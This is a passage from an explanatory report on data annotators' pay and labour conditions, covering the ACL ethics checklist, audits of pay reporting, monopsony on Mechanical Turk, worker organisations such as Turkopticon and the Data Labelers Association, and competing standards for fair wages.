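Authors who answer "yes" to a checklist question must point to the relevant section of the paper, and those who answer "no" must explain why. A "no" is not grounds for rejection. Authors who repeatedly leave out both the section and the explanation can have their paper rejected without review, but an incomplete checklist alone does not justify a full ethics review, according to ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*. The checklist therefore enforces disclosure more strictly than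 good treatment, since an author could report paying annotators $2 an hour and still have followed the instructions.

Reviewers consider an author's answers to the Responsible NLP Checklist when they assess a paper. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced a policy of including the completed checklist as an appendix to accepted papers at that conference and later ACL conferences, so readers can also compare the answers with the paper.

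CrowdWorkSheets, the framework that Díaz and colleagues propose, is more detailed, with 25 questions covering five stages: designing the task, selecting annotators, choosing a platform, analysing the labels, and releasing and maintaining the dataset. Some overlap with the ACL's questions about risks and pay. Others ask how annotators could contact the researchers, whether they knew how the data would be released, and whether they can withdraw their answers afterwards. Withdrawal is a familiar right in research with human subjects, but the ACL checklist doesn't ask about it. CrowdWorkSheets also asks how annotators disagreed and whether their backgrounds might explain it, because a majority vote can hide the views of a minority.

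### Do papers now report more about pay?

Kunilovskaya and colleagues' June 2026 audit gives the best evidence on this. They searched the titles and abstracts of papers from six ACL publication venues between 2018 and 2025 for 34 terms, such as "crowdworker" and "human evaluation", and found 1,995 candidates. They then used a language model to discard papers without human annotation and record up to 26 details about every annotation task in the rest. The final dataset covers 2,667 tasks in 1,603 papers.

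The researchers had earlier tested the model against human coding on 41 other papers, where it did about as well as a person overall but slightly worse on pay. In 81.2% of tasks, it agreed with the final human answer on whether annotators were paid, unpaid or not discussed, while two people agreed with each other in 84.5%.

The table compares the tasks in papers from before and after the checklist came into use.

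| What the paper reports about pay | 2018–2021 (766 tasks) | 2022–2025 (1,901 tasks) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Annotators were paid, with a figure | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| Annotators were paid, without a figure | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Annotators were unpaid | 9.0% | 15.3% |

The share of tasks with no information about pay fell by almost 26 percentage points. Model errors are unlikely to explain such a large change unless they differed greatly between older and newer papers. However, about six points of the fall came from growth in unpaid annotation. The model was instructed to classify authors' annotation of their own data as unpaid, even if the paper did not mention money, and authors did more of the annotation in the later period. Some of the apparent gain in openness may therefore reflect a change in who did the annotation.

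Across the whole period, papers reported how they recruited annotators for 90.4% of tasks but mentioned training for only 18.7% and language proficiency for 24.0%. Studies generally reported less when annotators judged a model's output than when they helped build datasets. The audit did not record consent, warnings or ethics review, so it cannot show whether Shmueli and colleagues' figure of 2% has improved.

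It also does not show that the checklist caused the improvement on pay. Kunilovskaya and colleagues scored each task by the share of relevant details that the paper reported, and compared the trends before and after 2022. Scores had been rising steadily since 2018. They moved up slightly in 2022, with no clear jump when the checklist arrived, and then rose more slowly than before. The slowdown affected both dataset-building and model-evaluation tasks, so the growing number of evaluation studies does not fully explain it.

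The checklist may have made official a practice that authors were already adopting. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS introduced a similar checklist in 2021, and ACL's *Ethics Review Questions* for its 2021 conference asked reviewers whether papers with new datasets explained how they paid annotators fairly. The test for a jump after the checklist used the combined score, so it could also have missed any improvement in the reporting of pay alone.

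The keyword search is more likely to find papers that highlight their annotation, so the true reporting rates across NLP may be lower. To check for bias, the researchers also drew a random sample of 3,000 papers from the same venues and years, of which 1,085 contained human annotation. Where the two samples differed significantly, the average gap was 5.2 percentage points. A few gaps were much larger, up to 18 points, but they were not all in the same direction. The comparison over time is probably more reliable than the exact percentages.

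Researchers who do not report pay may still have paid their annotators well. Kunilovskaya and colleagues treat missing information as a lack of transparency, not as evidence of mistreatment. A published figure does not prove fair pay either, because the audit counted hourly rates, payments per task and project totals alike. If a team reports paying 5 cents a label, readers cannot work out the hourly wage without knowing how long each label took.

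## The case for treating annotators as workers with labour rights

On the labour-rights view, annotators' low pay and weak protection come from how the market for their work is organised, so a requester who follows every item on the ACL's checklist and pays her own annotators well does little for annotators in general. Other requesters can carry on as before, and she may lose out to them.

Fort, Adda and Cohen (2011), in *Amazon Mechanical Turk*, made this argument to NLP researchers when MTurk was still fairly new to the field. They had heard someone at a tutorial boast of annotating a dataset for "less than one hundred bucks". In the surveys they collected, 20% of workers called MTurk their main source of income, and this group did more than a third of the tasks. These figures weaken a common defence of such low prices, which was that crowdworkers were students or stay-at-home mothers filling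 spare time.

They also doubted that pay was low because too many people wanted the work. They roughly estimated that only 15,000 to 43,000 of MTurk's registered workers were active, and requesters struggled to find speakers of some languages. They blamed poor information instead, comparing MTurk to the economist George Akerlof's market for used cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one offer a low price, so owners of good cars stop selling. On MTurk, requesters who could not tell careful workers from cheats offered low pay, so the careful workers left and were replaced by newcomers who did not yet know better.

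A lab that pays annotators properly must still compete for grants. If a rival offers ten times as much data for the same money, the funder will probably choose the rival, and the low price becomes normal. Fort and colleagues predicted this without data on grant decisions, but it explains how a well-meaning lab could be unable to pay properly.

One of their remedies was to use better suppliers. They recommended Samasource, later called Sama, because it guaranteed workers minimum pay. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) reports that workers have since sued Sama repeatedly over low pay and psychological harm. A lab that took the advice in 2011 could not have foreseen this, which is a reason to doubt that choosing a reputable supplier is enough.

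### Ghost work

For *Ghost Work*, Gray and Suri (2019) studied four platforms over five years, with more than 200 interviews and tens of thousands of survey responses from workers in the United States and India. They use "ghost work" to mean the human labour behind apps, websites and AI systems that customers rarely see and companies often hide. In their main example, an Uber driver shaves off his beard, and the company's software suspends his account because his new selfie doesn't match the photo on file. A woman in Hyderabad, whom they call Ayesha, compares the two pictures against a timer and clears him to drive. Uber sent the task through another company, CrowdFlower. If Ayesha's answer falls short of a preset standard, she isn't paid and has no real way to complain.

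Gray and Suri argue that employment law has no category for workers who depend on a platform but not on any one requester. When Gray asked people who posted tasks what they knew about the workers, the answers ranged from "I don't know" to "Why would I want to know that!?"

Gray and Suri do not regard such work as bad in itself. Their interviewees hoped to choose their hours, stay near their families and avoid hostile workplaces, much the same benefits that Horton praised. Supporters of labour rights can accept all of this and still ask why a woman who needs flexible hours should give up sick pay and a right of appeal to get them. Gray and Suri propose a safety net, work records that people can take to another platform, and union-like bodies to match workers with jobs and settle disputes. The legal scholar Matt Bodie, reviewing their book for Jotwell in 2019, found them frustratingly vague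 on the central legal question of who should count as an employee.

Hired annotators also have little say over their work. The sociologist Milagros Miceli and her colleagues spent several weeks at two annotation companies and found that clients and managers imposed the categories, which annotators largely took for granted. Researchers who attribute biased labels to annotators' personal views may therefore be blaming people who did not choose the categories.

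Some workers cannot show that they did the work. For *'Ghostcrafting AI'*, Rahman and Sultana (2025) interviewed 34 people in Bangladesh's platform industry, 15 of whom had done data annotation. Many saw it as a prestigious technical job. But clients and platforms made workers sign non-disclosure agreements, barred them from putting finished projects in their portfolios, and sometimes threatened legal action if they claimed credit. Workers who cannot show past projects to new clients have more reason to stay with their current ones.

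### How much power requesters have over pay

Monopsony is the power an employer has to set wages because workers cannot readily switch jobs. It can exist even when there are many employers, since workers may be unable to find the better-paid jobs or may prefer particular tasks enough to accept lower pay for them.

Economists measure this power by the elasticity of labour supply, the percentage change in the number of people who take a job when the pay changes by 1%. In a perfectly competitive market, a requester who paid slightly below the going rate would lose all her workers. Dube, Jacobs and colleagues estimated an elasticity of about 0.1 on MTurk in *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (2018), so a requester who cut pay by 10% would lose only about 1% of her workers. If 100 people would label a comment for 10 cents, about 99 would do it for 9 cents, and her bill would fall from $10 to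 $8.91.

One of the experiments they reanalysed used a task much like the sentiment labelling described earlier. The experimenters first posted a small job in which they asked crowdworkers whether they wanted to hear about future work. They randomly divided 1,800 of those who said yes into three groups and invited them to mark an Amazon review as positive or negative. Each group could see only its own rate of pay. The last column shows what the requester would owe for one label from each person who accepted.

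| Pay per label | Invited | Accepted | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 cents | 600 | 357 | $10.71 |
| 4 cents | 600 | 351 | $14.04 |
| 5 cents | 600 | 371 | $18.55 |

Raising the pay from 3 cents to 5 brought in only 14 more people. Because the requester must pay everyone the higher rate, the 14 extra labels add $7.84 to her bill, or 56 cents each. Unless an extra label is worth that much to her, she is better off offering 3 cents and accepting slightly fewer workers.

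The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance, but other evidence supported the same conclusion. Two experiments offered crowdworkers who had finished one task a randomly chosen bonus to do more, and found elasticities of about 0.05 and 0.23. Dube and colleagues also examined about 645,000 batches of tasks posted between 2014 and 2017. They used machine learning to predict each batch's pay and how long it would take to fill from its description, size and time limit. Batches that paid more than predicted filled only slightly faster, which implied an elasticity of about 0.08.

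The standard formula for what a profit-maximising employer pays under monopsony is:

wage = value of the work × e / (1 + e)

Here e is the elasticity. A worker gets 80% of the value she produces at an elasticity of 4, and about 9% at 0.1. Dube and colleagues used a fuller version that covers both attracting and keeping workers, and calculated that MTurk workers received less than 20% of the value of their work. This figure is what the model implies if requesters use all their power, not a measurement of what the labels were worth to them.

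The elasticity also describes how people already on the platform responded to one requester's price. Over several years, low pay might drive more of them away. *Integrated analysis of informality, minimum wage, and monopsony power* (2025) reports that estimates for other labour markets vary greatly with the method. One common method gives a median elasticity of about 14, at which workers would receive 93% of the value they produce. The MTurk experiments are stronger evidence than most because they set pay at random, but they cover only small tasks on a single platform. A lawyer choosing between expert marketplaces may have much more bargaining power.

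Kingsley, Gray and Suri found in *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets* that 10% of requesters posted over 98% of the tasks on MTurk. Dube and colleagues cite this finding but give more weight to differences in workers' tastes and the difficulty of comparing jobs. Crowdworkers could not sort tasks by real hourly pay, because the list did not show how long a task took or whether the requester was likely to approve the work. Amazon could have added this information, but may have had little reason to if requesters were more willing than workers to leave the platform.

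Monopsony also complicates the structural argument. In a perfectly competitive market, a requester could not pay much above the going rate and stay in business, but a requester with power over wages can pay more. Individual requesters therefore have more control over pay than the structural argument implies, and less excuse for underpaying. The evidence still supports the case for common rules, because a requester who pays 3 cents loses hardly any workers to one who pays 5.

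### What annotators' organisations asked for and won

Crowdworkers in the United States cannot simply form a union and bargain, because antitrust law treats independent contractors as businesses. If they agree on a minimum price, they risk being accused of price-fixing. Their first successful tool was a way to review requesters.

Two graduate students, Lilly Irani and Six Silberman, asked MTurk workers what should go in a workers' bill of rights. Their paper, *Turkopticon*, reports that of the 67 who replied, 35 complained of unfair or arbitrary rejections, 26 wanted faster payment and 7 explicitly asked for a minimum wage or payment. The survey led them to build Turkopticon, a browser extension that displayed workers' reviews of requesters beside the tasks on offer. At its peak, 20,000 workers used it each month.

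After ten years, however, Amazon had done nothing about the problems the reviews described. In *Turkopticon*, her history of the project, Irani (2025) writes that the company had in effect left volunteers to look after workers. From 2019, crowdworkers took over Turkopticon and turned it into a campaigning organisation. They avoided naming a fair minimum wage, because workers disagreed so strongly about it, and campaigned instead against mass rejections, which almost everyone opposed.

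Their 2021 petition asked Amazon to limit the damage when a requester rejected a whole batch. Under their proposal, the requester could still refuse to pay, but only the first ten or so rejections a day would lower a worker's approval rating. They also wanted Amazon to consult workers' forums. The petition gathered a few thousand signatures, and Amazon met the organisers but changed nothing. In 2022, a company called AI Insights rejected all 70,000 of its one-cent tasks. Amazon later admitted that the rejections were wrong, but would not compensate the workers for the $700 in lost pay or the damage to their ratings.

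Turkopticon won regular contact with MTurk's staff and a process for restoring accounts that Amazon had suspended by mistake. Both gains depended on Amazon's cooperation and on MTurk, which Amazon decided in 2026 to close. The group had already announced in 2024 that it would widen its mission and campaign for data workers worldwide.

The Data Labelers Association (DLA) began with ten Kenyan data workers who came together in late 2023. They wanted to form a trade union but found this difficult in Kenya, so they launched an association in early 2025, according to Arets, in *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*. Its vice-president, Ephantus Kanyugi, had freelanced for the outsourcing firm CloudFactory, where regular employees had insurance, pensions and maternity leave but freelancers were paid only for the hours they worked. The founders had trained thousands of annotators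 and still had their contact details. The DLA gained 339 members in its first week and 800 within a few months, though Kanyugi said most kept their membership secret for fear of reprisals. In Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*, one member said she had lost her job for speaking up on behalf of others.

The DLA wants collective agreements with the intermediaries between annotators and AI developers. It is also promoting a code of conduct that calls for employment contracts, "equitable pay", freedom of association, breaks and psychological support, according to AFP (2025). By March 2026 its demands included an end to harsh non-disclosure agreements. Its most concrete result so far is promising but falls short of a signed agreement. Kanyugi told Arets that CloudFactory was willing to offer longer contracts, better pay and travel expenses.

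Moderators voted to form the **African Content Moderators Union** at a meeting in Nairobi in 2023. The union has worked with the DLA, and in June 2026 the two joined other Kenyan groups in calling for an international convention on decent platform work (The Standard, 2026). Its members' best-known disputes have been in the courts.

**The Data Workers' Inquiry** makes less direct demands because it is a research project. Miceli and the Distributed AI Research Institute support content moderators and annotators in countries including Kenya, Syria and Venezuela who investigate and write about their own working conditions. This method is meant to avoid having academics speak for workers, which Irani says frustrates crowdworkers. In an account published by the Data Workers' Inquiry, the DLA says its early conversations with the project's researchers gave it "both clarity and confidence". The project's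 testimonies are good evidence of their writers' own experiences of the work, but they cannot show how common those experiences are, because contributors are often activists.

The four groups have won public attention, allies and help with individual cases, but much less on pay and contracts. Supporters of labour rights can reasonably say their theory predicts this result when companies have no duty to bargain. The same result would also be likely if the companies could easily replace the workers.

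### Would stronger rights drive the work away?

Zwolinski's warning that costly rules can drive work away applies especially to online work, because moving a job to another country requires little more than changing who can log in. If Kenya required outsourcing firms to hire annotators as employees, with sick pay and pensions, a Nairobi annotator might lose the job to someone abroad or to a language model. Horton argued that good policy would require trying to quantify such trade-offs.

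The main economic reply is that under monopsony a minimum wage can raise both pay and employment. *How has labour market power evolved?* (2021) explains that employers with power over wages hire too few people because attracting one more means raising everyone's pay. A minimum wage removes that reason. In the review-labelling experiment, a requester who valued each label at 10 cents would have bought 357 labels at 3 cents rather than pay 5 cents for every label to get 14 more. With a legal minimum of 5 cents, every label would cost 5 cents anyway, so the requester would buy all 371.

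The gain in employment is small, and it depends on the label being worth more than the minimum and on the requester having no cheaper way to get it. If a model can label the review well enough for a tenth of a cent, the requester will stop hiring people at 5 cents, and may already have stopped when the price was 3. The MTurk estimates date from when models were poor substitutes for human labellers, so the reply is now weakest for the simple tasks that the evidence comes from. It is stronger for expert work, which developers buy because models still do it badly.

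Kenya is also a hard case because workers there seem easy to replace. Kanyugi told Computer Weekly that employers have little incentive to pay more because they "already have someone in the pipeline" when a worker leaves. He saw his own pay on the platform Remotasks fall as more people joined. Fort and colleagues attributed low pay on MTurk partly to a shortage of good information, not a surplus of workers, but Kanyugi describes a surplus. According to Arets, 12 million young people enter the labour market across Africa each year, while the economy creates only 3 million formal jobs. With so many people looking for work, an employer may pay little without having any unusual power over wages, and a high minimum wage could reduce the number of jobs.

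Annotators' organisations look beyond national law because a firm can escape one country's rules by moving to the next. An international convention would make this harder, although it would bind only countries that ratified and enforced it. Weak rights have not kept the work secure. Amazon decided to close MTurk even though its workers had no minimum wage or collective agreement.

The objection is also mainly about pay and benefits, but much of what annotators have asked for would cost requesters little. Letting annotators take their work records to another platform, or join an association without being dismissed, does not make their labels more expensive. Turkopticon's petition would not have required anyone to pay for rejected tasks, but Amazon did not agree to it.

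## How much annotators earn and what counts as fair pay

An advertised rate covers only the time that somebody pays for, whereas the effective hourly wage counts the rest as well:

effective hourly wage = total pay ÷ (task time + searching + waiting + training)

Task time includes rejected work. Any fees that workers pay to receive their money come off the total pay.

Suppose a writer joins a project that advertises $40 an hour. In two weeks she does 20 hours of tasks, but the requester refuses to pay for two of those hours, so she earns $720. She also spends an hour finding the project, four hours at her computer waiting for tasks, and three hours on unpaid tests and training.

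| Time counted | Total hours | Hourly wage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approved tasks only | 18 | $40.00 |
| Plus rejected tasks | 20 | $36.00 |
| Plus searching | 21 | $34.29 |
| Plus waiting | 25 | $28.80 |
| Plus tests and training | 28 | $25.71 |

Short projects pay less per hour overall than long ones at the same rate, because training comes at the start. If the client cancels after the writer has done only six hours of tasks, she earns $240 for ten hours of searching, training and work, or $24 an hour, even with no waiting and no rejected work.

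Time spent waiting for tasks is the hardest to count toward an annotator's hours, because a requester might object that she is free to cook dinner while she waits. A reasonable test is whether she would lose the work by leaving her screen.

### Mechanical Turk before it closed

Two teams measured unpaid time on MTurk by recording workers' browser activity. Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017), in *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, used logs from an extension that showed workers the hourly pay of tasks. Between September 2014 and January 2017, the logs covered 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 people who had chosen to install the extension.

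The median worker earned $1.77 an hour, and only about 4% earned more than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. Each worker's hourly wage was calculated by dividing their total reward by the time between accepting each task and submitting or returning it. But workers often accepted several tasks at once to reserve them, so this method counted some minutes more than once. Removing the overlaps raised the median to $2.11. Also counting gaps of up to a minute between tasks lowered it to $1.99. None of these medians accounts for searches for work that lasted longer than a minute.

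The median hourly wage gives someone who tried MTurk for an hour the same weight as someone who worked there for a year, and half of the workers earned less than $12 in total while using the extension. But beginners' pay does not fully explain the low median. Dividing all workers' total earnings by their total working time, counting overlapping time once and including short gaps, gives about $2.50 an hour.

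Returned tasks, which workers accepted but did not finish, took up 45,778 of the 143,981 hours that the extension recorded. That figure probably overstates the time lost. The typical returned task lasted 28 seconds but the average was over six minutes, so a few very long ones account for most of the hours, and workers may have left those open while doing something else. Among tasks with a known outcome, rejected ones took up only 0.7% of the time. Hara and colleagues suggest that workers may have returned tasks to avoid a rejection, so they could have lost more time to the threat of rejection than to rejections themselves.

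The average requester paid $11.58 an hour for completed tasks, but the median wage was below $2 an hour because low-paying requesters posted far more of the work. The requesters' average counts someone who posted a single well-paid survey as much as the requester who posted 405,709 tasks. Pay also varied by type of work, with a median of $1.13 an hour for transcribing images and $10.30 for evaluating videos.

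Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021), in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, looked more closely at unpaid time. They recruited 100 workers through an MTurk task and mailing lists from their earlier studies, and paid each $10 to use a browser extension for a week. The extension recorded when workers searched for tasks, checked their earnings, wrote to requesters or worked on a task that timed out before they could submit it.

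The median wage was $3.76 an hour for time on tasks and $2.83 once the researchers included unpaid time. On a median day, a worker spent 67 minutes on tasks and 33 minutes on unpaid activities. The most time-consuming of these was working on tasks that timed out, which took about four and a half minutes a day. The researchers undercounted where they were unsure, leaving out breaks and time spent reading instructions, and counting a worker as active on a page only if she moved the mouse, scrolled or typed.

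Experienced workers lost less time. The 21 participants who did tasks reserved for workers with Amazon's "Masters" status spent about 20% of their time unpaid, compared with 43% for the others. Those 21 may have been better at finding work, or had more of it to choose from.

These figures are out of date. US legislators quoted the $1.77 median in a letter about data workers worldwide, according to UCLA Anderson Review, but the data are about ten years old and cover only one platform, which has since closed.

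### American annotators in 2025

The union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States between April and July 2025. They tested the questions on union members, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through workers' networks. People with complaints about their jobs were probably more likely to see it and answer, so the results may make conditions look worse than they are for annotators in general.

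The 137 people whose wages the groups analysed reported medians of $15 an hour and 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $22,620 over 52 weeks of work. The median hourly wage was $21 for full-time employees, $14.60 for part-time employees and $20.50 for independent contractors. The contractors' figure is based on only 21 answers. It also makes them look better off relative to full-time employees than they are, since American contractors pay the employer's share of payroll tax as well as their own, and 56% of them said they received no pay for training.

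The $15 is a reported rate, and unpaid waiting lowers the effective wage. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone with the median rate and hours earns $435 a week. Three unpaid hours of waiting would reduce her effective wage to $13.59 an hour, and eight would reduce it to $11.76. Both are above the federal minimum wage but below Missouri's minimum at the time, $13.75.

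Only 22 respondents had ever calculated their pay with waiting time included. Of these, 73% believed they had earned less than the minimum wage for some period. Workers who suspected they were earning too little had more reason to do this calculation, so the percentage should not be generalized to all annotators.

Organised pressure has raised some of these rates. People who rate Google's search results once earned as little as $10 an hour. In 2023, with the union's support, they won an immediate rise to $14 and a promise of $15 by the end of the year.

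### Platform workers in Egypt

Pay is much lower in dollars for annotators in poorer countries who compete for small online tasks. In *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux and colleagues, 2025), platform workers reported averaging $58.76 in earnings a month and 12.3 hours a week on platforms. Their tasks included annotating text and images for AI, but also testing apps and promoting social media posts. Most were young men, and 385 had used UHRS, a Microsoft platform for small tasks. Egyptian platform workers can't be sampled at random because no register of them exists, so workers on other platforms may earn quite different amounts.

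A month has about 4.33 weeks, so 12.3 hours a week is about 53.3 hours a month, and $58.76 a month is roughly $1.10 an hour. The report's figure is $1.22. Assuming a four-week month would give $1.19, which would explain most of the difference.

Dividing average earnings by average hours gives only a rough guide to what people earn per hour. Suppose one worker makes $100 in 20 hours and another makes $10 in 40. They average $55 for 30 hours of work, which implies $1.83 an hour. Their actual hourly wages are $5 and 25 cents, so neither $1.83 nor the average of their wages, $2.63, is close to what either worker earns.

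The Egyptian earnings were uneven. Nearly half of the workers who reported their earnings for the previous month had made less than $30, while about 4% had made more than $300. These few high earners pull up the average of $58.76, so most workers probably earned well below it. The typical worker's hourly wage could still be close to $1.10 if they worked fewer hours.

Raymond and colleagues point out that the average income is less than half of Egypt's minimum wage of 7,000 pounds a month, or about $147. But the minimum wage is for a full-time job, and over a 48-hour week it comes to about 71 cents an hour. The average platform worker therefore seems to earn more than the minimum per hour but far less per month. The main problem may be a shortage of work as much as the rate. Three quarters of respondents said they depended on platforms to pay their bills.

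Collecting their pay can also take workers time and money. One worker described waiting 39 days for an intermediary to release her pay, then waiting again to move it from PayPal to a card. Another 120 respondents said they had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to get what platforms owed them. Any commission they paid would lower their effective wage further.

Piece rates are even harder to interpret when the time per task is unknown. Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan who works for five platforms from her home in Colombia, earns between 5 and 25 US cents a task, according to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025). At those rates, she would earn $15 an hour if each task paid 25 cents and took one minute, but only $1 an hour if each paid 5 cents and took three minutes.

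### What expert marketplaces advertise

At the high end of the market, PYMNTS reported that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, covers more of the market. The board checks the public listings of AI training platforms every hour, and on 4 December 2026 it counted 3,988 open roles with a stated hourly rate.

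Rates vary widely between platforms, even for similar work. The table compares the platforms with the highest and lowest median rates in four fields, regardless of where they hire.

| Field | Highest median | Lowest median |
|---|---:|---:|
| Medicine and nursing | $180 (Handshake AI) | $37 (Invisible) |
| Law | $141 (IXO) | $20 (RWS TrainAI Community) |
| Finance and accounting | $180 (Surge AI) | $18 (Volga Partners) |
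| Software and IT | $110 (IXO) | $30 (Rise Data Labs) |

Part of the difference in pay comes from hiring in different countries. But even among roles open to US residents, the best-paying platform in a typical category advertised 4.35 times as much as the worst-paying one. Some of the remaining gap must reflect differences in the jobs, since a single field can include both surgeons and nursing graduates. Still, a lawyer who applies to only one platform could miss much better pay elsewhere.

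Advertised rates do not show how many people get the work or how many hours they are given. Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI, advertised $30 to $50 an hour for experts in 2025, according to Dawn. Yet Outlier contractors in five countries told AlgorithmWatch that they were not paid for most of their training and meetings. A language specialist in Portugal said that what she earned "very roughly corresponds to the absolute bare minimum wage".

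Annotators' income can also fall sharply without a cut in their hourly rate. Katya, the former content marketer who wrote model answers, had worked on her first Mercor project for two days when it paused. A few days later a supervisor announced that it was cancelled, 凤凰网 reports. She had been counting on the money for the first and last months' rent on a flat. The advert that led her to Mercor promised at least $45 an hour. At $45 an hour, two eight-hour days would bring in $720, which is good pay for two days but would be poor pay for a month.

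### Five standards applied to one task

Wage surveys don't determine what annotators ought to earn. Suppose a university lab in St Louis, Missouri, hires one annotator in St Louis and another in Cairo to compare pairs of chatbot replies. Each can compare 40 pairs an hour, counting all unpaid time, and their answers are equally good. There are at least five ways to decide what the lab should pay them.

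| Standard | St Louis, per hour | Cairo, per hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| Requester's minimum wage | $15.00 | $15.00 |
| Worker's minimum wage | $15.00 | $0.71 |
| Local living wage | $20.00 | $2.50 |
| Equal pay for equal work | Any rate | The same rate |
| Half of the value created | $20.00 | $20.00 |

The minimum wages are Missouri's in 2026 and the Egyptian figure worked out above. The living wages and the value of the work are invented for the example.

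**The requester's minimum wage** is the simplest rule to follow because the lab knows its own minimum wage and doesn't need to find out where each crowdworker lives. The lab also gains nothing by looking for the country with the weakest protection. At 40 pairs an hour, the lab would pay both annotators 37.5 cents a pair.

The rule would also let a lab in Cairo hire the St Louis annotator for 71 cents an hour, though its supporters could fix this by requiring whichever minimum wage is higher. A more serious problem is that $15 is about 21 times the Egyptian minimum, so many more people will want the work than can have it. If ten people each spend half an hour refreshing a web page to get one hour of work at $15, the group spends six hours in total, including the hour of work, and earns $2.50 an hour. The lab would have to limit who can apply, or much of the extra pay would only make up for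 the time people spend competing for the work.

**The worker's minimum wage** avoids that problem and keeps the work affordable. Scale AI told the news agency AFP, in a report carried by Dawn, that it pays at least the minimum hourly rate in the countries where it operates. According to the same report, Remotasks, another Scale subsidiary, pays about one cent for tasks that can take hours. Kanyugi, of the Data Labelers Association, likened such wages to "modern slavery". Both statements about pay could be true if the company counts only the time it expects a task to take. Only four of the 16 platforms in a review covered by Allwork.Space's *Report Finds Widespread Worker Exploitation in Online Gig Economy* (2025) ensured that workers earned a minimum wage.

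A national minimum wage is also a political decision and may have little to do with what people need. In the example, the Cairo annotator would get less than two cents a pair, and the lab would have an incentive to move the work to wherever the minimum was lowest.

**A local living wage** starts from the cost of living instead. The usual method is to price a basic household budget and divide it by the hours that the household's earners can work:

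living wage = monthly household budget ÷ (number of earners × monthly hours each)

If a family needs $5,200 a month in St Louis or $650 in Cairo, and has the equivalent of one and a half earners each working 173 hours a month, the living wage is about $20 an hour in St Louis and $2.50 in Cairo. The result depends on what the budget includes and how many people each earner supports. With only one earner, the Cairo figure rises to about $3.75.

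An hourly pay standard cannot guarantee a living income to someone who gets only 12 hours of work a week. An Egyptian annotator who works 53 hours a month at $2.50 an hour would earn about $133, which is below the monthly minimum wage. Requesters who rely on the same people for months could help them more by guaranteeing hours than by paying a few cents more per task.

**Equal pay for equal work** rules out different rates for the two annotators but doesn't set how high the rate should be. The lab could satisfy it by paying both $3, if the law treated the St Louis annotator as a contractor with no right to a minimum wage. The principle is most useful for explaining why workers resent unequal rates. One Egyptian worker told Raymond and colleagues that tasks paying $20 in Egypt paid $450 abroad. That is one person's estimate, but the complaint makes sense even if the real gap is much smaller.

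Supporters of local rates can point to living costs, but that argument applies more to rent and food than to the laptop an annotator needs for the job, which may cost as much in Cairo as in St Louis. It also doesn't apply to money saved for studying or living abroad.

**A share of the value created** would let annotators benefit when their work is worth a lot. If an hour of comparisons is worth $40 to the developer, an even split would give the annotator $20. But that value is hard to measure, because one comparison has almost no effect on a chatbot trained on millions, while all the comparisons together may be essential. A developer may not know what a dataset was worth until long after paying for it, and some datasets turn out to be worth nothing. Annotators who depend on the income would probably not want to be paid less because a developer was unlucky.

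Mercor pays contractors about two thirds of its revenue. This share is sometimes easier to discuss because the revenue is known. It shows how the marketplace divides the client's money, but not how much the client gained from the data. Contractors could receive the same share whether they earned $150 an hour or $15.

A local living wage is the most defensible minimum for requesters to pay, because it is based on what workers need rather than on how much their government chose to protect them. Requesters may owe more than this. A developer that can easily afford the St Louis rate cannot cite a lack of money as the reason for paying the Cairo annotator an eighth of it. For a small academic project that cannot check where annotators live, the higher of the two minimum wages is a cruder but more practical standard.

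Whichever standard a requester adopts, she has to apply it to the effective wage. If a third of annotators' time is unpaid, as in the MTurk study by Toxtli and colleagues, a task must pay $22.50 per hour of task time for them to earn $15 an hour overall. Requesters might fairly argue that a platform with a bad search page should cover some of that cost, but until it does, the cost falls on either the requester or the annotator.

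### Does higher pay produce better data?

Experiments only partly support the self-interested case for paying annotators more, which is that better pay reliably improves the labels. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Mason and Watts (2009) randomly varied MTurk workers' pay for putting traffic images in order and solving word puzzles. People on higher rates did more tasks but were no more accurate. They also thought their work was worth more, which may be why the extra money did not make them try harder.

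In that study, how requesters paid mattered more than how much they paid. Paying for each completed puzzle produced better work for less money than paying for each word found. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Slivkins and colleagues (2015) tested bonuses for accurate answers. The bonuses improved quality in tasks such as proofreading, where workers who try harder catch more mistakes, but not in tasks where extra effort makes little difference.

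The effect of pay on data quality may also depend on how low the pay is to begin with. Litman, Robinson and Rosenzweig (2015) compared American and Indian workers on MTurk and found that pay affected the quality of the Indian workers' data but not the Americans'.

Experiments like these mostly test whether the same people work more carefully for more money. They are less suited to showing whether low pay drives careful people away over several months, as Fort and colleagues argued it did on MTurk. The experiments also predate chatbots that can do many of the tasks. A worker on a low piece rate can now paste the question into a language model, and a higher rate alone would not stop her from doing so.

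Paying for less time than good work takes threatens quality more directly. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69% of respondents had to meet average times for their tasks, and more than half of those said the times were often too short for accurate work. One rater described having five paid minutes to check whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video lasted three hours. If he took ten minutes, he was still paid for five, which halved his hourly pay. Nobody compared these workers' accuracy under shorter and longer limits, so the survey shows an incentive to rush but not how many errors resulted.

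Requesters owe annotators fair pay even if it has no effect on the data, because an annotator's rent is the same either way.

### Records that would settle the factual disputes

Platforms already hold much of the data researchers need, including when each worker logged in, accepted a task and received payment. A random sample of accounts, including those of people who had given up, would not be limited to workers who choose to take part, as browser extensions and union surveys are. Researchers would still have to ask people about time spent elsewhere, since a platform doesn't record when someone is also searching rival sites.

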